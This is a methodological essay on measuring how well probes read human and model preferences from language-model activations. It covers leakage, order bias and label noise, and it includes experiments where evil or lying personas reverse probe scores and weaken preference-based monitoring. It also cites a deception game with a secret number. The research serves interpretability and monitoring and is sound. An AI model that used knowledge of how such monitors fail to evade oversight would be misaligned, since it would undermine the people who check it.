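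Other projects found higher agreement between raters of the same kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 72.6 per cent agreement among the people who labelled its training data. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69 per cent when they judged helpfulness separately. The result depends heavily on which agreement figure one uses.

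| Assumption about the raters | Wrong labels | Ceiling | 61.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% agreement, equally careful | 24.5% | 75.5% | 73% |
| 63% agreement, researchers never wrong | 37% | 63% | 94% |
| 72.6% agreement, equally careful | 16% | 84% | 67% |

Kirin's other results help to rule out the 94 per cent figure. A small nonlinear network scored 64.9 per cent on the same pairs (95 per cent interval 63.8 to 65.9), which is above the 63 per cent ceiling in that row. So either the crowdworkers were wrong less than 37 per cent of the time or their errors were not random.

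In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated check that flagged an even higher share of HH-RLHF labels, 39 per cent, as possibly wrong. Using that share as e would give the probe a corrected accuracy of 102 per cent. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so the flagged share can't be a rate of random flips. Pan and colleagues also argue that errors in preference data are not spread evenly, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

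### When the errors are not random

The correction assumes that label flips are unrelated to the content of the replies, and therefore to the probe's own mistakes. Uneven noise breaks this assumption, since pairs that are hard for raters may well be hard for the probe too. The failure is more serious when raters share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful as a common source of error. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Because such errors are predictable, a probe trained on these labels will learn to score replies with links higher, and will then agree with the wrong labels.

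Suppose that 245 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the probe agrees with 615 of the 1,000. If the label errors are random, the probe agrees with 67 of the wrong labels because it makes mistakes of its own. If it has learned the raters' bias, it might agree with 196 (80 per cent) of the wrong labels.

| | Random errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right label | 548 | 419 |
| Agrees with a wrong label | 67 | 196 |
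| Observed accuracy | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Rejects a wrong label | 178 | 49 |
| True accuracy | 73% | 47% |

The observed accuracy is the same in the second case, and the formula would still give 73 per cent, but the probe is worse than chance at finding the better reply. A probe's true accuracy equals its observed accuracy when it agrees with exactly half of the wrong labels, and falls below it when the probe agrees with more. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove a general version of this in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. A model's agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy if, on the examples people get wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A probe that has learned the raters' bias can fail to meet this condition.

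Agreement between raters can't reveal the problem and may hide it. If two raters are both impressed by dead links, they will agree with each other, so an estimate of e based on their agreement will be too low.

It's unclear how much of this affects HH-RLHF. Length is probably not the main cause, since Kirin found that picking the longer reply matches the label in only 51.8 per cent of pairs. Bai and colleagues' preference model scored a fluent, subtly wrong account of American elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. The model may have learned to favour confident prose, although Bai and colleagues suggest that the example was unlike the training data. On the other hand, their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if training had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' random errors.

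There may also be no right answer to predict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that disagreement sometimes reflects real differences in values, and that some raters pick a reply without preferring either. If so, a corrected accuracy of 73 per cent measures how well a probe predicts a verdict that nobody holds. The uncorrected figure measures how well the probe predicts what a particular group of people will click on, and the probe could still be good at that.

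Correcting for noisy labels can raise or lower an estimate of accuracy, depending on the kind of error. Random errors make a probe look worse than it is, while labeling errors that the probe has learned to reproduce make it look better. If the difference matters, the most direct test is to have careful raters relabel a few hundred pairs without seeing the original labels or the probe's scores, and then score the probe against the new labels.

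## Evaluation errors that change the accuracy

Correcting an accuracy for noisy labels is only useful if the researcher measured the accuracy properly. Kirin's paper on reading people's preferences from a small model's activations shows how wrong the measurement can be. The paper went through three versions in 2026.

| | Version 1 (April) | Version 2 (July) | Version 3 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
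| Small neural network that compares two replies | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between two replies | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |

The model, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times on every token, so each pass refines the activations from the one before. Kirin fed it pairs of conversations from HH-RLHF and left its weights unchanged. Kirin calls the network in the table an evaluator. It has about 5 million weights, and Kirin trained it on 50,000 pairs. The linear probe used the same kind of activations, averaged over the tokens.

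In April Kirin presented the 95.2 per cent accuracy as strong evidence that preference monitoring was feasible, at least in Ouro. The figure was suspiciously high. Kirin estimated that raters disagree on 25 to 30 per cent of these pairs. If their errors are random and independent, accuracy should not exceed about 82 to 85 per cent. Kirin noticed the conflict and suggested that the evaluator measured consistency with Ouro's own values, not agreement with the raters. But the test still scored the evaluator against the raters' labels, so the same limit should have applied.

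### The preferred reply always came first

The evaluator takes two replies and outputs one score. A score above zero means it picks the first reply. In Kirin's test the preferred reply always came first, so an evaluator could get every pair right by always picking the first reply. An early evaluator gave every pair a score of about +13 and was 100 per cent accurate on both training and test data. Kirin found the problem by swapping the replies, and then trained new evaluators with the order swapped at random half the time.

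The evaluator behind the 95.2 per cent figure was less crude, but it still strongly favoured the first reply. In version 3 it gets 94.9 per cent of pairs right when the preferred reply comes first and 19.2 per cent when it comes second.

Scoring each pair in both orders separates the evaluator's opinion of the replies from its liking for first place. Write f(A, B) for the score when A comes first, and define

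content = [f(A, B) − f(B, A)]/2

order = [f(A, B) + f(B, A)]/2

Then f(A, B) = order + content, and f(B, A) = order − content, so swapping the replies changes only the sign of the content part. If A is the preferred reply, the evaluator judges the content correctly whenever the content part is positive.

In Kirin's July audit, the order part averaged 1.26 and was typically one and a half times the size of the content part. If a pair has an order part of 1.26 and a content part of −0.4, the evaluator rates the rejected reply higher on content. With the preferred reply first, the score is 0.86 and the test counts a correct answer. With the replies swapped, the score is 1.66 and the evaluator picks the rejected reply. The original test always put the preferred reply first.

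The two accuracies in version 3 imply that the pairs divide roughly like this:

| What the evaluator picks | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The preferred reply, in either order | 19% |
| The rejected reply, in either order | 5% |
| Whichever reply comes first | 76% |

Averaging the two accuracies gives 57 per cent, because the evaluator gets each pair in the bottom row right once and wrong once. The corrected figure, 64.7 per cent, is higher because it uses the sign of the content part, which recovers a weak preference even when the evaluator picks whichever option comes first. That preference is right for about 60 per cent of the pairs in the bottom row.

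The order of the options also affects other trained judges. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) had models pick the correct one of two mathematical proofs, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was right 94.9 per cent of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8 per cent when it came second. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward model RRM-7B scores 75.8 or 29.6 on the same test, depending on the order of the replies. *FormalRewardBench* counts an answer as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders. Kirin's evaluator would score about 19 per cent by that standard, so accuracy "corrected for order" can still refer to quite different measures.

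The usual remedy is to randomise the order in training, as *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) does, but this may not be enough. In July Kirin wrote that the preferred reply had also come first throughout training, whereas version 1 and a companion paper from November, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), both describe random swapping. If the order was swapped at random, the evaluator kept its bias even though half of its training examples penalised it.

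### Why the swap test missed it

Kirin ran a swap test on the evaluator in version 1. The scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94 across 100 pairs, which Kirin took as good evidence that the evaluator was comparing the content of the replies.

If the order part is the same for every pair, the two scores are order + content and order − content, and their correlation is exactly −1 whether the order part is 0 or 1,000. The correlation also doesn't depend on the labels, so an evaluator that preferred the worse reply every time could still have a correlation of −0.94.

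The same test had produced two better clues. Swapping the replies reversed the sign of the score for only 25 per cent of pairs, and the two scores for a pair added up to 2.51 on average, when the sum should have been about zero. Kirin reported both numbers in April but attributed them to a harmless offset in the scores.

Kirin also tested the evaluator after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The order part in the table below is half the average sum of the two scores.

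| Epoch | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Average order part | Sign reverses on swapping | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | +0.52 | 57% | −0.92 |
| 2 | 95.2% | +1.26 | 25% | −0.94 |
| 3 | 89.5% | +0.82 | 44% | −0.97 |
| 4 | 67.2% | −0.11 | 96% | −0.96 |
| 5 | 62.4% | −0.19 | 96% | −0.97 |

The accuracy rises and falls with the order part, while the correlation barely changes. After epoch 2, the evaluator was probably becoming less biased toward the option in first place instead of overfitting, and its accuracies at epochs 4 and 5 are probably close to what it can achieve without that bias. Kirin, who concluded in April that the evaluator had peaked at epoch 2 and then overfitted, chose the epoch with the highest test accuracy and therefore the most biased evaluator of the five.

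The training accuracy was another clue. The order was random in training, so a bias toward whichever option came first couldn't raise the accuracy, which stayed between 60 and 70 per cent. Kirin spent seven days and eight training runs trying to get it above 70, then decided that the random swapping made it misleadingly low. The training accuracy for epoch 2 was 64 per cent, which turned out to be much closer to the true accuracy than the test result was.

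### Mirrored rows in training and test

The linear probe had a different problem, which was in how its data was split. For each pair, Kirin subtracted the rejected reply's activations from the preferred reply's to get Δ. Each pair supplied two rows, Δ with the label "preferred reply first" and −Δ with the label "preferred reply second". This is a sensible way to stop the probe from favouring a position. But Kirin divided the rows at random between training and test, so many pairs had one row in the training set and the negated row in the test set.

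The probe's score is w·Δ. If training makes w·Δ positive, then w·(−Δ) is negative, which is the right answer for the mirrored row. The probe can get this right without detecting preferences at all. It would do just as well if the preferred replies had been labeled at random, provided it could fit the training rows, and Kirin's probe had at least 2,048 weights to fit about 1,000 examples.

The probe's exact symmetry, which Kirin had cited as a safeguard, does protect against order bias. But it made the leakage worse here, because anything the probe memorised about a training row would necessarily fit the mirrored row too.

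A probe that labelled individual replies as preferred or rejected had the same kind of leakage, but here it lowered the accuracy. For 74 per cent of the test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training data. The two replies follow the same conversation, so their averaged activations are very similar. A probe that has memorised "preferred" for one will tend to give the other the same label, which is always wrong. If it got all of these replies wrong and 54 per cent of the rest right, it would score 14 per cent. Kirin reported 21.75 per cent, far below chance.

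Kirin's probe, which saw only one reply at a time, got Ouro's preferences backwards. Researchers tend to look for errors when a result is too good, but this one was strangely bad, and Kirin treated it as the central discovery. Kirin concluded that Ouro must store preference as a comparison between replies. In July Kirin refitted the probe, keeping both replies from each pair on the same side of the train-test split. The new probe scored 54.2 per cent, slightly above chance, and Kirin withdrew the claim.

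*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes an independent case in which the data also come in near-identical pairs with opposite labels. Splitting the data by row gave an accuracy of 24.4 per cent at one layer, while splitting by pair gave 56 per cent at the same layer and about 88 per cent at the best one. An accuracy well below chance on balanced data is therefore a good reason to check the split before looking for an explanation in the model.

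### Conversations cut too short

Version 2 fixed the leakage but had a different error, which lowered the measured accuracy instead of raising it. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair are identical until the final reply, so cutting long conversations to a fixed length can remove the part that differs and leave two copies of the same text. This happened to 649 of the 8,000 test pairs in version 2.

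For these identical pairs Δ is zero, so the probe's score is zero too. The test counted only scores above zero as correct, so it recorded 649 errors on pairs that no probe could have got right. The 56.5 per cent in version 2 corresponds to about 4,522 correct answers. Dividing these by the 7,351 pairs that still differed gives 61.5 per cent, the figure in version 3. The error had therefore reduced the probe's measured lead over guessing by more than 40 per cent. Counting each identical pair as half right, as for a guess, gives 60.6 per cent.

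A limit on answer length can also corrupt the labels. In the companion paper, Kirin had Ouro solve school mathematics problems and fitted probes to predict whether its answers would be correct. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6 per cent of the answers counted as correct. Kirin then used a limit of 448 tokens on other problems from the same test, and 94.2 per cent of the answers that the software could read counted as correct. Many of the original answers had been labelled wrong only because the model reached the limit before it finished.

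Smaller mistakes in preparing the text can also matter. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, the software inserted the start-of-text marker twice for one model, Mistral-7B. The probe performed at chance, and fixing the mistake changed both its score and the choice of layer. Errors like these are harder to notice than leakage because a disappointing score looks like a valid result.

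### What the corrected figures support

An accuracy of 61.5 per cent on 7,351 pairs has a sampling error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so the probe clearly does better than chance. It also beats the simple alternatives Kirin tried. Choosing between the replies by their length or by the overall size of their activations gets 51.8 to 52.9 per cent of pairs right. Ouro's activations therefore contain some information related to people's preferences beyond the length of the reply.

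Version 1's other claim, that Ouro stores preference as a comparison, has much less support. In version 2, Kirin still reported a small advantage for the probe given both replies, which scored 56.5 per cent against 54.2 for the probe given one. But the single-reply probe had a harder task, because it had to label each reply separately instead of choosing between two. When Kirin used its scores to choose between the replies, accuracy was 55.5 per cent, and the advantage shrank to one point (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 1.95).

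Even a large advantage wouldn't have shown how Ouro stores preference. If a and b are the activations for the two replies, the probe's score for the pair is w·(a − b), which equals w·a − w·b, the difference between two separate scores. A probe that scores one reply at a time can therefore do the same job with the same weights. Fitting on differences may still find better weights, because subtraction removes what the two replies share, such as the topic of the conversation, but that advantage would come from the fitting method.

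To show that Ouro stores a comparison, a researcher would need a scorer that can't be split in this way and that beats the best scorer that can. The evaluator is nonlinear, so it could in principle be such a scorer. But version 1 also includes a network that scores each reply separately, and Kirin reported 65 per cent test accuracy for it, about the same as the evaluator's corrected 64.7. The July audit didn't check the 65 per cent figure, so this is weak evidence, but there is no sign that comparing the replies improves accuracy.

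These results all come from one author, one family of models and one dataset, and they concern people's preferences, not Ouro's. The size of the corrections is therefore little evidence of how far off other published figures are. The task-choice probes fitted to Gemma read one task at a time, which rules out mirrored rows and order bias, but near-duplicate tasks on both sides of the split could still distort their measured accuracy.

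### Leakage in other studies

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of published errors from 17 fields and found leakage in every field, affecting 294 papers in all. They define leakage broadly, as a relationship between inputs and labels that exists only because of how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Their eight types include duplicates, using test data to select features, and test examples that are not independent of the training examples. Kirin's mirrored rows are an example of the last type, as are samples from one patient that a medical study splits between the training and test sets.

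Kapoor and Narayanan did their own case study on civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed older statistical ones. They checked 12 papers that had published their code and data, and found errors in four, the only four that claimed an advantage for the complex models. After correction, the advantage disappeared or, in one case, fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC.

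How much leakage inflates a probe's accuracy depends on the data and the method. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), the task is to detect false answers to questions about scientists, with several questions about each person. For Llama, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.904 when the questions were split at random between training and test sets, but only 0.765 when all the questions about a person were kept in the same set. Another method's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) ran a similar comparison on five models, keeping all variants of a problem together, and the results changed by no more than 0.003. A careless split is a reason to recheck a result, but the result may still be right.

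The same caution applies to Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They use linear probes to compare six methods of training models on preferences, and report accuracies from 76.6 to 97.0 per cent. Like Kirin, they build mirrored rows, +Δ and −Δ, from each of 10,000 pairs of replies. They evaluate by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part a probe fitted to the other four. They do not say whether both rows from a pair stay in the same part. If they assigned rows at random, about four-fifths of the test rows would have had their mirror image in the training data, a problem that keeping pairs together would avoid. The high accuracies alone don't show that there was leakage, since their preference data may be much cleaner than HH-RLHF. Leakage would distort their conclusions, which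 are about differences between training methods, only if it helped some probes more than others.

A careful split doesn't help if the probe's input already contains the answer. Kirin's companion paper originally claimed to predict, before Ouro answered a logic question, whether it would be right. The probe read everything up to the line headed "final answer". A later audit of 1,557 answers found that 56 per cent had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe's accuracy may partly have come from answers Ouro had already given. A task-choice probe would have the same problem if it read activations from after the model had named its choice.

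### Choosing the layer on the test data

Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the measured accuracy, and the error is larger when there are more layers to choose from or fewer test examples. Suppose 12 layers each have a true accuracy of 60 per cent and the test has 500 examples. Each layer's measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and if the 12 results were independent, the highest would on average be 3.6 points too high. With 8,000 examples, it would be 0.9 points too high. The real effect should be smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are not independent.

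The results in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) agree with this. With 12 layers per model, choosing the layer on the test data raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. The effect can be larger. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models of electrical activity in the brain, scores fell by 0.034 on average, and by as much as 0.191, when the researchers used separate validation data to choose the layer. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed better than the model's final output only because of how the researchers chose it.

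Sinha and colleagues report each model's accuracy at the layer with the highest held-out accuracy, so luck probably raises their figures slightly. With 10,000 pairs, this effect should be small compared with the 20-point gap between their lowest and highest results. If there were also leakage, choosing the layer this way would matter more, because the highest-scoring layer might just be the one that makes memorising easiest.

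### A checklist for a reported accuracy

Kirin's two main errors were invisible to each other's checks. A perfect split does nothing about order bias, and scoring both orders does nothing about leakage. A reader who wants to rely on a probe's accuracy can ask whether the researchers did the following:

1. **Split by source.** All rows that come from one pair, question or person belong on the same side, and the code should stop if any cross over. Even after correcting the first paper, Kirin found 195 identifiers shared between training and test data in the companion paper, and removing the overlap lowered an accuracy from 66.9 to 62.7 per cent.
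2. **Look for duplicates.** *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a probe that scored close to 1.0 even where there was nothing to find. A search for exactly equal lists of activations showed copies in both training and test.
3. **Repeat everything with meaningless labels.** *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shuffled the labels and reran its whole procedure 200 times per layer to see how well it scored by chance. With mirrored rows, the researcher should toss a coin for each pair before making the rows. A leaky probe will then score far from 50 per cent. Shuffling the finished rows breaks the link between mirror images and hides the leakage.
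4. **Score both orders.** For anything that compares two options, the report should give the accuracy in each order as well as the accuracy of the content part.
5. **Count identical inputs and ties.** The researchers should say how many pairs the length limit made identical, and how they scored them.
6. **Choose on separate data.** This covers the layer, the epoch and the size of the penalty on the weights.
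7. **Compare the result with a floor and a ceiling.** The floor is what reply length or something equally simple can achieve, and the ceiling is what the noise in the labels allows. The 95.2 per cent would have failed this check on the day Kirin published it.

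## Whether the probe reads a preference or a description

Even a correctly measured accuracy doesn't show whether a probe reads a model's preferences or just recognises the kinds of task the model usually likes. If topic explained 60 per cent of the variation in a model's utilities, a probe that recognised only the topic would reach a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with those utilities, but its scores wouldn't change if the model started to favour phishing emails.

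### What would tell them apart

Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it represents some other property. An ice cream can be good, which is evaluative, or cold, which is descriptive. The two kinds of probe should give different results when the model's preferences change and the task stays the same. A probe that reads "harmful" should give the phishing email the same score, while a probe that reads "how much I want to do this" should give it a different one.

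An ordinary test on held-out examples can't show whether a probe reads a preference or a description. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates why with a simple game. The system prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In ally conversations, the true number and the number the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted to those conversations could be reading either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In a version of Gemma trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number in rival conversations, meaning it ranked them almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation, with about twice as many examples, scored 1.000. In a Llama model, two probes that were both right about every held-out ally conversation scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the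 same rival conversations.

"Harmful" and "disliked" are similarly hard to separate in Gemma's default persona. Researchers need cases where the two differ to find out which one a probe reads. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format* describes what can happen without such cases.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart with perfect accuracy. But each kind of problem came from a different dataset, and when the researchers removed the differences in format, accuracy fell to chance.

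*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes three grades of evidence. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on new examples of the kind used for fitting. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without refitting, still predicts it correctly after someone changes the input in a way that changes the property. It is steerable if editing the activations along the probe's direction changes behaviour as a real change in the property would. A probe that reads only a description can pass the first test, so evidence that a probe reads a preference has to come mainly from the other two.

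### Control tasks

A probe may also learn the answers itself, using the activations only to recognise which example it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the standard test for this. They worked on probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. The activations contain nothing about these labels beyond the identity of the word, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define

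selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In the language model ELMo, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

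*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe only memorises each word's label. This is a fair criticism of selectivity as a measure of how much grammar the activations contain, but it matters less if the researcher only wants to know how much a probe can memorise.

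A control task can also test whether a probe relies on a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying activations from a point in a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying from early points succeeds more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained one set of control probes on random labels shared by all activations at the same position, and another on real labels shuffled among the activations at each position. All 50 real probes beat the shuffled controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

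An equivalent control for task preferences would give each topic a random utility and test how well a probe can predict it. A linear probe would probably do very well, because topics are easy to recognise. This would show how much of the real probe's accuracy could come from recognising topics, though it wouldn't make the real probe worthless. Shuffling the real utilities within each topic would then show whether the probe picks up anything beyond the topic. Gilg and colleagues don't report either control, but they address the same concern by testing their probes on new topics.

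### Topics left out of training

They sorted the tasks into 14 topics, including maths, coding and fiction. Besides the ordinary test, they fitted a probe to 13 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each topic had been left out once.

| Correlation with utilities | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Topics seen in training | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

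A probe that had learned only the average utility of each topic would fail this test. For a new topic, its best prediction would be the average of the others, and since leaving out a disliked topic raises that average, its pooled predictions would correlate negatively with the true utilities. So the probes must have learned something that applies across topics. They could still be reading a description rather than a preference, because the topics overlap. Harmful requests, security questions and attempts to manipulate the model are separate topics, but a probe that has learned to score two of them low will probably score the third low too.

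Gilg and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the output of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to test how well description alone predicts utilities. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and this one has no part in Gemma's choices. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations both predicted utilities better than the encoder probe did, and by a wider margin on topics left out of training.

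The choice of encoder matters a great deal here. The earlier report on Gemma, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a much smaller one and compared three sources of activations on left-out topics:

| Source | Correlation on left-out topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma after post-training | 0.82 |
| Gemma after pre-training only | 0.63 |
| Small text encoder (22 million parameters) | 0.35 |

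A commenter pointed out that such a small encoder wasn't a fair comparison and suggested the Qwen one. When tested, the Qwen encoder nearly matched the result for the pre-trained model, so much of what had looked like a signal inside Gemma was available from a good description of the task.

It is unclear what the probe reads in the pre-trained model, which hasn't yet learned to be an assistant with steady preferences. The report suggests that this model may already represent what the character it is writing would value, and that post-training reuses this. Alternatively, it may have complex descriptive features that happen to track value, much as an animal might represent "this leads to food". The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 doesn't show which explanation is right, because the probe read different tokens in the two models. In the post-trained model it read a token that marks the start of the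 assistant's turn, and in the pre-trained model it read the last token of the prompt. The author accepts that post-training may just teach the model to gather information at the turn marker. The commenter proposed a better test, which is to predict each model's preferences from its own activations and from the other model's, and see whether its own work best. This would require two models with clearly different preferences.

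The signal also appears early in the network, which is another reason for caution. Gilg and colleagues found that probes at layer 2 of Gemma's 62 layers already reach a correlation of about 0.6, while the best layers in the same comparison reach about 0.83. After two layers the model has done little processing, so this part of the accuracy probably comes from fairly simple features of the text.

### Removing the direction and fitting again

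A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Gilg and colleagues removed this direction from the stored activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. If ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, removal replaces each x with

x − (x·ŵ)ŵ

which the original probe can no longer tell apart, because ŵ times the new list is always zero.

The new probes predicted utilities almost as well as the original on familiar topics, but accuracy on left-out topics collapsed after one direction was removed. So Gemma's activations contain several directions that predict its preferences, though most of that information is specific to the topics used in fitting. A researcher who tested one of the later directions only on familiar topics would have reported nearly the same correlation and missed its poor accuracy on other topics.

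This makes the left-out-topic test much more informative than the ordinary one, but it doesn't make the original direction unique. The next direction predicted other personas' utilities about as well as the original did, so it can't encode only facts about topics.

### Changing the preference and keeping the task

The best evidence that the probes read more than a description comes from experiments that change the model's preferences but keep the task the same. In the simplest version, the prompt says something like "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese". On tasks about the subject in the prompt, the change in the model's choices and the change in the probe's scores correlated at about 0.95. Across all tasks, including unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.65, according to the earlier report.

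A descriptive probe might pass this test by detecting that the prompt and the task both mention cheese and that the prompt is enthusiastic. Gilg and colleagues therefore tested conflicting preferences. For example, the task might be a maths problem about cheese, and the prompt might describe the model as loving cheese but finding maths tedious, or the reverse. The change in the probe's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at 0.86 when the instruction covered only the subject, and at 0.88 when the prompt gave opposing instructions about the subject and the type of task. The prompt doesn't specify which preference should take priority, so the probe seems to follow how the model resolves the conflict. Some of the correlation could still come from a crude tally of liked and disliked features.

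The most delicate test changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character the model is to play. In one version, for example, the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI, and in the other the character finds them painfully dull. When the two versions were compared, the probe ranked the task matching the changed sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Random ranking would put it first in about one case in 50. In the other four Gemma cases, the matching task came second, behind a similar one.

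This edit should not affect a probe that reads only the task, but it could affect one that reads whether the prompt describes the subject favourably, which is also a description. Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should not respond to the edit, though they acknowledge that their tests don't hold every feature of the context fixed. The biography results do rule out the simple explanation that the probe has only learned to detect whether a task is a maths problem.

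### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

The change most relevant to monitoring is one that makes harmful tasks attractive. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. They gave the model a ready-made reply that carried out each request, read the probe at the end of the reply, and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful one. They repeated this with a prompt that cast the model as a man who enjoys cruelty.

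| Harmful minus harmless | Default persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions higher, as an evaluative probe should. The gap between the versions in the encoder's scores shrank by about two-thirds but didn't change sign, so a good part of the shift is detectable from the text alone. A persona prompt for Aura, an AI character that believes it has experiences, narrowed the gap on Gemma without reversing it, which suggests that the reversal isn't just an effect of having a persona prompt.

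The result doesn't hold in every setting. On Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't cross it. The same happened on both models when the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's request, before any reply. At that point, and with no persona prompt, the text encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the model's probe.

This weakens the case for screening requests before the model answers. Under an evil persona, harmful requests would still score below harmless ones, so an alarm triggered by a reversal of that order would not go off. A developer could instead watch for a narrowing gap between the two sets of scores, but the harmless Aura persona also narrows it.

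Tests with true and false statements also gave mixed results. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, the Gemma probe's usual gap of 1.9 between true and false statements became −1.84. But a plain instruction to lie reversed the text encoder's scores as well. Gilg and colleagues fitted the encoder's probe to the same utilities as the others, so it may have picked up some evaluative information. If so, it is a harder baseline to beat than a purely descriptive one.

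### Steering the choice

If a direction represents how much the model favours a task, changing the activations along it should change what the model picks. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks and, at layer 23, added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, with a strength of up to 6 per cent of the activations' average size. Across 150 pairs, each shown in both orders, the chance that Gemma picked a given task rose from about 1 per cent when they subtracted the direction from that task's activations to about 99 per cent when they added it. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

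They chose the 6 per cent limit after seeing the results, and some of the tasks had also been in the trial they used to pick the layer. Neither choice could plausibly produce an effect this large. Changing only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down worked much better than pushing it up, perhaps because Gemma's preference for most harmless tasks is already near its maximum.

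The earlier report found a much weaker effect, a shift of about 17 percentage points on pairs where Gemma had no strong preference. A likely reason is that it used the direction from layer 31 for steering. The probe predicts utilities best at that layer, but the later experiments found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26.

Steering shows that the direction is related to choice, but leaves some doubt about what it represents. It could represent what the instructions call for or what the reply will be about, rather than a preference. Gilg and colleagues could make the evil persona pick harmless tasks by raising those tasks' activations, which is evidence against simple obedience to a persona prompt. But they say they haven't excluded every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out.

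### Why steering failed on Qwen

The probe predicts utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering hardly works on Qwen. At the best of six layers, the swing was 0.06, against 0.94 for Gemma. The swing never exceeded 0.17, even at steering strengths up to 40 times the original setting, which is twice the activations' average size. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious.

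Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering along a single direction is known to work less well in such models. The probe's weights could also be the problem, because the best direction for reading a quantity can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one number in the activations is the preference plus some noise, x₁ = u + n, and another is the noise alone, x₂ = n. The best probe is x₁ − x₂, which recovers u exactly. A real change in preference would alter only x₁, but steering along the probe's weights also pushes x₂ the other way, even though x₂ contains only noise.

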